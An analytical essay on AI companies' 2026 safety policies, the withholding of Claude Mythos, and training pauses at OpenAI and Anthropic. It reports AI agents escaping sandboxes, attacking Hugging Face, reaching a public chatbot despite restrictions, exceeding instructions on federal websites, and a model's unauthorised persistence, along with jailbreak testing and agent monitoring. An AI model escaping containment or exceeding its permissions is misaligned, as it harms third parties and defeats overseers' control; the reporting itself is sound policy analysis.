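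| What Anthropic owes at that threshold | A case that it has made the risk acceptable | Work towards its own published safety goals |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including those against using Claude to make chemical and biological weapons, and weakened only its promises about the future. Under version 2 of its policy, it committed to strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless. It commits to weaker ones under version 3 and promises to add more if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

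### The promise to delay if Anthropic leads

The promise about a lead is in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current on 2 December. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the promise has two conditions:

- "We have developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model."
- "We have clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model."

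If both conditions hold, Anthropic "will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". It "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic needs a strong argument that the danger is under control before it can proceed, so it may have to delay even if it hasn't found the danger significant. This is stricter about risk than the promise described in February's news coverage, which was to delay if Anthropic both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

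Anthropic's promise is much less strict about the lead. It gives no number of months for "soon" or for "significant". A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic leads only if no competitor will soon cross the same threshold. There are two ways to cross it. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI progress to double in speed, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. This second way counts only if it is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely.

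Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it is far faster than it would have been without AI's help.

Anthropic can't see its rivals' private models, so it will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. It acknowledges that it will often have to judge whether the promise applies without enough information. The promise therefore doesn't bind Anthropic when it is unsure of its lead, even though uncertainty about the danger is a reason to delay. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model uses its whole lead, but Anthropic could resume development once its lead stopped being significant.

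Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what development may follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. They need approval from both only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. Anthropic doesn't say who judges whether it has a lead, although the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

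The appendix covers two other situations. If every competitor near the threshold has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them and delay until it can. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic made no promise for a close race against careless rivals, which is where race models predict the fewest precautions. But it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix leaves out. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it had always been free to pause in such cases.

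### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Kaplan told *TIME* in February that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argues in the policy's introduction that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

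Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its test results were rarely clear enough to do so. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

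The old policy would also have required safeguards that Anthropic thought it couldn't build alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no way to have the necessary safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

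He also thought the old rules gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. If a company has to stop once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff will be tempted to find that the model hasn't quite crossed it.

### Did Anthropic break a commitment?

Critics say it did. One recalls more than a dozen conversations in which employees compared the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, and told him he should hold the company to it. Others said people had chosen jobs because they believed Anthropic would pause. Another complaint was that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

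Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023, answers that they were meant to push companies to build safeguards faster and to give regulators something to copy. He says a voluntary pause was never a main goal, and his early writing on the subject did discuss escape clauses. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal, and was surprised by how few specific broken promises people had described to him.

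The critics have the stronger case, at least about what Anthropic led people to believe. Williams and Freund, who largely accept the company's reasons for the change, agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct that impression. The escape clause is only a partial defence. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a particular rival that had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but in version 3 Anthropic gave up the general promise before the situation it feared had arisen.

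It is harder to judge whether the change made the world less safe. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They think it is better for a company to admit that it is unlikely to pause than to keep a promise it won't follow, and they value the new reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they point out that a pause by Anthropic would have been a convincing sign of danger, and that a report that admits a high risk but defends going ahead won't get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

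### Did the promise apply in November 2026?

Anthropic's view of its own position changed quickly that autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the document the company filed with regulators before selling shares to the public. On 26 October Anthropic wrote that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold for automated research. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

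The judgement was close. In August Anthropic had said publicly that the acceleration was less than a factor of two, but METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the same report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models hadn't crossed the threshold.

It is also unclear whether the declaration met the first condition of the promise. In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The policy allows the company to count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed, so the promise could still apply, but only if Anthropic was about to develop a model that did meet the threshold. The filing doesn't specify which future models the company had in mind or when it expected them.

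The second condition was probably not met, because Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that OpenAI wouldn't soon reach the same threshold. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best public model on Raschka's index, but the leading American companies had been only weeks apart earlier in the year, and OpenAI's record of pretraining loss showed that OpenAI had also sped up sharply.

Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and would publish more. Under the policy, it plans to log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and outside review of its reports on this work. None of these plans requires a delay. The policy's stronger measures, including security that would probably stop even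 well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, are recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Mowshowitz similarly took the October filing to mean that, apart from letting outside evaluators in, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's point about self-deception, because Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. Under the old policy, that admission could have had serious consequences for the company. But a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things, and an admission with minor consequences is weaker evidence of how a company would behave if the consequences were serious. A better test came on 30 November, when Anthropic delayed a training run, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its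 latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

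## Was holding back Claude Mythos in 2026 a lead spent on safety?

In 2026 Anthropic kept its best model from the public, as it had in 2022. This time it had better evidence of a lead and a specific danger to reduce, because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic let selected defenders use the model for two months before it sold a model of the same class to everyone. By waiting, it gave up sales but probably little research progress, since its staff had the model throughout.

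### From February to July

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Without human help, it also wrote exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. Anthropic says it withheld the model mainly because of these skills, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to do so.

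Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme for defenders that the company launched on 7 April. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but it hoped to sell models of that class once it could detect and block their most dangerous answers.

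On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such models. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5. It gave Glasswing partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

Amodei counts the delay from February, which makes it three and a half months. But the model was still unfinished then, and an early version that outsiders tested was much weaker at hacking than the one partners received in April. If Anthropic would otherwise have launched on 7 April, it chose to delay the release by nine weeks.

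The US government then imposed a delay on Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

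According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The 19 days offline are evidence of the government's caution, not Anthropic's.

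### How far ahead was Mythos?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its nearest rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also came out that spring and was about three months ahead of the same trend. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore closer to four months of normal progress, and could have been much shorter.

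Epoch AI found weaker evidence of a lead in finding flaws. Mythos Preview found only one new flaw, a minor one, in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview did raise fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which saves defenders time. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a researcher with early access who said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months or even years.

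The lead in general ability may have been small too. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam in which Claude went from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful.

Other developers caught up within months. GPT-5.5 was already close to the early version of Mythos Preview. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits. Attackers can run that model without Anthropic's safeguards. Defenders therefore had about six months, from April to October, before anyone could download a similar model.

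### What defenders fixed

Glasswing uncovered flaws much faster than people could fix them. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

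*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported. By 2 November, they had fixed 629 of 5,087 (Anthropic, 2026). The share fixed had doubled to 12%, but by then GLM-5.3 was available and Anthropic's models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws in total.

These counts leave out partners' fixes to their own products, which may be much more numerous. According to Epoch AI, 21 large software organisations disclosed serious flaws at well over twice the 2025 rate in April and more than three times that rate in May. Some of the increase probably came from the money Anthropic and others were suddenly spending to find flaws, and the same spending might have found many of them with older models.

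In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reported other problems with Anthropic's figures. When the project was nearly five months old, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 92% as serious and the maintainers 51%.

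### The safeguards

Anthropic could release Fable 5 with so many flaws still unfixed only because it had built new safeguards. In the month before launch, it moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. They built classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

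Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a whole class of harmful answers, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about hacking, some disguised with 30 publicly known tricks, and it complied with none.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, including most questions about biology and chemistry, so that it could launch sooner. One classifier also protects the company's lead by looking for attempts at distillation.

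### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October Amodei cited the Mythos delay as evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, had criticised the company's response to a backlash over its leaked draft of a federal AI law. He listed nine things that made him doubt what Anthropic stood for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the list and summarises Amodei's reply of 21 October:

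| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has signed $500 billion of computing deals, lets Claude "lead" 26% of AI development tasks and spends heavily on speeding up AI research | This is ordinary business and began before he called for pacing |
| It dropped its promise to pause alone, and wrote a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment | The company needs flexibility |
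| It played down Claude's break-ins to outside systems in a letter to Congress, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and drafted a bill that would override many state laws | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei answered by listing nine decisions that he said had improved safety at a commercial cost. Besides delaying Mythos, Anthropic had supported California's AI safety law SB 53, built strict biological safeguards, published an essay on AI policy and clashed with the Pentagon. It had also backed limits on chip exports, refused to sell to companies controlled from China, published long reports on its models and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. In his view, these far outweighed Calvin's list. He also repeated his "race to the top" argument and said the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier, which would justify much of the spending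 Calvin objected to.

Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were expensive, although he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Calvin could also agree that they were expensive, because most of his first four points concern how fast Anthropic is going. Amodei's list mostly shows that the company will give up money and political goodwill, which it can do while still moving fast. The chip team and the computing deals came before Amodei's call for pacing, which is a fair defence against a charge of hypocrisy but doesn't show that the company was slowing down.

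Of Amodei's nine decisions, the Mythos delay most clearly gave up time. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. That is plausible for the public market. In April, the best model Anthropic sold to ordinary customers trailed Google's on Epoch AI's general index, while a stronger Claude was available only to Glasswing's members.

### Other reasons to hold back

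Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to sell Mythos Preview widely in April. It set the later price for partners at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, against $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Even in June, it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then remove it and restore it "when sufficient capacity allows". If computing power was short, the delay lost fewer sales than Amodei implies. But a company short only of chips could have sold the model to anyone at a high price, without limiting its partners to cybersecurity work or giving away so much use.

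In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's findings give some support to his claim about finding flaws, but they show a real improvement in exploiting them. But Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that a company that spends over $1 billion training a model earns nothing back while withholding it. Publicity was probably a welcome side effect, and it reduced the cost of withholding the model.

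Glasswing could also have been a way to win large customers, since partners were to pay once their free credits ran out. But even at the higher price, about 50 organisations using the model for security work would have been a poor substitute for the whole market, and they included Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors. The danger explains the restrictions better than any of these other explanations, but the shortage and the publicity both suggest that Anthropic sacrificed less than it seemed to.

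### Anthropic's own use of the model

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for months but delayed widespread internal use by only 24 hours. It spent that time checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's systems, its first review of this kind. By April, staff were using the model "extensively in the course of our day-to-day work".

In an internal survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic concluded that the model was nowhere near doubling the pace of AI progress, but it was less confident of this than it had been about any earlier model. It attributed the model's jump in ability to causes other than AI assistance. That judgement was about how Anthropic had built Mythos. Mowshowitz noted at the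 time that any gains from using Mythos for research would take a few more months to appear. METR's autumn estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic, mostly from AI assistance, fits that timing.

Anthropic kept developing new models while it held back Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as versions of "a new large language model", so the company spent the spring on more than making Mythos Preview safe to sell. Moving staff to safeguards must have slowed some other work, and lost revenue may have meant fewer chips later. But rivals could not train their models on Mythos Preview's answers, and Anthropic may have had more computing power for research because it served fewer customers. Its private lead could easily have grown during the delay.

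The delay also addressed only the danger of criminals using the model, not the danger of the model misbehaving inside Anthropic. Anthropic rated the second risk as very low, though higher than for its earlier models, and had seen early versions take reckless actions during internal use. The government's order in June did restrict some internal use, because it also barred Anthropic's non-citizen employees from the new models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

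## How much did the training delays of 2026 slow the leaders?

Anthropic kept developing new models while it withheld Mythos Preview, but later in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training. OpenAI paused some training in late July, after its AI agents attacked another company, and again in September, after an agent got past its security. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies continued much of their other work during these delays. Forecasters who modelled Anthropic's delay estimate that it will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

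### The Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. It ran them as agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that is normally cut off from the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had picked Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing their test, according to *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down.

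OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the break-in. Another reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company had already paused some work on Astra by 7 August because it could not rule out "critical" abilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to stop developing such a model until it had adequate safeguards, so it was partly keeping that promise.

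OpenAI had already resumed some of the work by the time it announced the pause. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September.

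OpenAI used the time to reduce access to its systems, better isolate its riskiest work and build a new monitoring system. AI classifiers now watch the agents and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, puts the extra computing power for monitoring at about 20% of what the monitored agents use.

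Over time, this monitoring could use up more of OpenAI's lead than the two-week pause did, because it will have to continue as long as OpenAI runs agents that might escape. If OpenAI used all its research computing for agents of this kind, couldn't buy more chips, and made progress in proportion to its computing power, it would have to run about 17% fewer agents and would lose a month of progress every six months. The real loss must be smaller, since pretraining, for example, doesn't involve agents that need watching.

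### The September pause

The new protections failed within five weeks. During an information-search test on 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access got past the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it had paused training of its most advanced models. According to Kahn, this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its improvements in August. The incident was much smaller than the July attack, but OpenAI's response was broader in one respect. Micah Carroll, who works on the company's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped".

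Inference means running a finished or partly trained model. If OpenAI's researchers couldn't run their best models, they couldn't use them to write code or design experiments. Each week of OpenAI's September pause therefore probably slowed research more than a week of most other delays, though OpenAI could still use its weaker models. By comparison, Anthropic had delayed widespread internal use of Mythos Preview by only 24 hours.

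OpenAI set no date for restarting training. It said it would first confirm that it had closed the gap and have testers attack the system again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer.

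On 28 September OpenAI separately delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI lost some sales by holding the model back, but the delay by itself did not stop it from developing the next one.

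The training pause may also have cost OpenAI less commercially than it appears. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan earlier in September. If the chips used for training could also serve customers, OpenAI could have switched some of them over during the pause.

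Some people online suspected that the August announcement was marketing, or feared that laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. As 刘 points out, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether such an explanation was genuine. In September, at least, OpenAI had an obvious safety problem, and it had no apparent reason to invent one that made its August repairs look inadequate.

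### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay had no comparable trigger, and Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, lay behind it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he is convinced that at the most dangerous stage of development, AI companies need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely." According to the essay's passage on the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It mainly wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety is too slow by January.

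| | OpenAI, from late July | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | An agent's escape from a test environment | A higher safety standard for the next model |
| Length | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | No end date set | At least six weeks |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Training and running the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
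| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Work with less capable models | Research and the use of existing models |

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those six weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose the announcement if it were a cover. That is some protection, but an employee could easily believe the delay was genuine even if it barely changed the schedule. To judge how much the delay slowed Anthropic, outsiders would need to know when it had planned to start the delayed training and what its computers were doing during those six weeks.

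In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and by the end of November the company had begun working with some of them. Their job includes verifying that Anthropic follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. They may now be able to confirm a delay without publishing details that would help competitors. Fudenberg and Koh thought this kind of verification would make mutual restraint easier.

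Anthropic will also wait 14 days after finishing a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment. Anthropic will have to decide which models qualify, and it could shorten or drop the wait. The restriction doesn't stop safety researchers from studying the model during the two weeks.

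The company was also moving researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post said the number was significant and thought the move was one reason to take the slowdown seriously. Moving researchers could easily matter more than the date of one training run, because reassigned researchers can't keep improving the next model's training methods while the run waits.

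### Proposals that nobody has adopted

Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier company to observe a much longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. The law would also require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic calls its voluntary measures "first steps" towards this system, but only its evaluators and its 14-day wait closely resemble what he proposes.

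On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also propose a series of capability thresholds and say developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, reads the essay as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits", because the limits can change. That is too dismissive if the safeguards have to come first. But the two principles he quotes contain no dates or numbers, so whether they would have delayed anything in 2026 depends on where the thresholds are and who decides that the safeguards are sufficient.

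### Why six weeks may mean only two or three days

The best available estimates of what Anthropic's measures would achieve come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its researchers use a model of AI development in which AI does more and more of the research that improves it. They compare the dates on which AI reaches various milestones with and without a given restriction. Because the future pace of AI development is so uncertain, each estimate is the median of a wide range of possible delays.

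Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives results for two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best humans at AI research and so can fully automate the field, and the second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. He gives only one figure for the pretraining delay, and it covers the arrival of dangerous capabilities in general.

| Measure | Status | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
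|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Proposed as a law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Anthropic is doing it | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | |

If Lifland is right, the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by about 5–7% of that time, or two to three days. While the run is on hold, Anthropic's staff can keep preparing for it, improve existing models with reinforcement learning and use those models to do research. When pretraining starts in January, the run should benefit from what they have learned, so the resulting model may be better than one begun in November. When it is finished, it could be almost as capable as the model Anthropic would have had by that date without the delay.

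The waiting period affects Anthropic differently, because it limits the help that researchers get from each new model. If AI assistance doubled the speed of research every month, a company that could only use models at least two weeks old would work at about 72% of the speed its newest model allowed. If the doubling took six months, it would work at about 95%. The same rule therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest, which is when advocates of the lead-then-slow strategy most want a slowdown. The waiting period also applies to every new model, whereas Anthropic has postponed only one pretraining run. If researchers get each model late, they also start using it late to build the next one, so the delays add up.

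These results depend heavily on how much AI contributes to research. If it contributes less than the AI Futures Project expects, holding back a new model for two weeks will matter less. The pretraining delay could slow Anthropic by more than two or three days if the next model was going to bring a large improvement that the company couldn't get any other way. Lifland thinks two or three days is a slight underestimate. His figures for the longer waiting period, however, are generous, because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If a law covered only major new models, companies could partly avoid it by improving their models a little at a time.

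The estimate for the 14-day wait also assumes that Anthropic keeps the wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress. If only Anthropic does so, OpenAI might reach some of the milestones first, and the world would gain less than the two or four weeks in the table. Lifland still calls the wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful as practice, though he would like a longer one and, ultimately, an international agreement that gains many years.

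Amodei calls the pretraining delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. His assessment differs widely from Lifland's because he considers the delay to the next model's release, while Lifland considers the delay to research. If Anthropic releases its next model six weeks late, customers may see half of a three-month lead disappear. If its research falls behind by only two or three days, about 97% of that lead remains. Anthropic may therefore temporarily lose revenue and much of its market position, but very little of its ability to build the following model. Lifland's measure is better for judging how much extra time the world gets to prepare for dangerous AI.

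The six weeks could still be useful. If Anthropic's security work succeeds, a small loss of time could make a later, longer slowdown much safer. Any alignment improvement the company makes before pretraining may also carry over into everything it builds from the resulting model.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Pachocki's warning

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their training while many of their own staff argued that no company could slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories blamed "intense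 competitive pressure" for companies' inability to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

In a September essay, "An Alien Mind", OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay appeared and, two days after it, announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The pause in late July had clearly not left OpenAI without better models.

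Pachocki may still have been sincere. He wrote "for much longer", which allows a few more weeks or months at full speed, and he might have been unable to persuade his colleagues to stop sooner. But his warning said what companies should do, and OpenAI paused training again only after the escape on 20 September. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was more suspicious of such warnings. He pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, which would make it easier to check whether a company had slowed down.

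By 11 September, Altman had used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories. Amodei's first essay on pacing, published the same month, called for common limits. The US government showed little interest in imposing a slowdown. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In late September President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers, but Condon quotes Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

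The training delays weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI did so twice, and Altman said in August that the field needed common standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and its share price rose nearly 16% that day. But these delays were short or partial, and the letter's signers were worried about much longer ones. A company may be able to delay one training run by six weeks and still be unable to stop capability research for a year.

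One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that Anthropic had found it easier to slow down because safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. The timing fits Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that a company is more willing to hold back if it can see its rival doing so. But Amodei doesn't give this as a reason, and he had called for a slowdown before OpenAI's September pause.

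### Does stopping after an accident count as spending a lead?

A leader that stops after an accident uses up some of its lead, because its rivals can keep working. But the decision is weak evidence of whether being ahead made the company more careful. A developer in last place would also have had good reason to stop if its agents were attacking other companies, since it might be harming the public and couldn't trust its own test results. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause. OpenAI's stated reasons concern its safeguards and Astra's abilities, not how far ahead it was.

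OpenAI still had some choice. It could have tried to repair the sandbox while its largest training run went ahead, and in September it could have kept running its best models for research. Under some race models, a change in how much danger OpenAI saw would explain its choices. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that fear a catastrophe enough will pause even without a lead. An accident can raise that fear much faster than a company can build a lead, which may be why OpenAI slowed down in such a close race.

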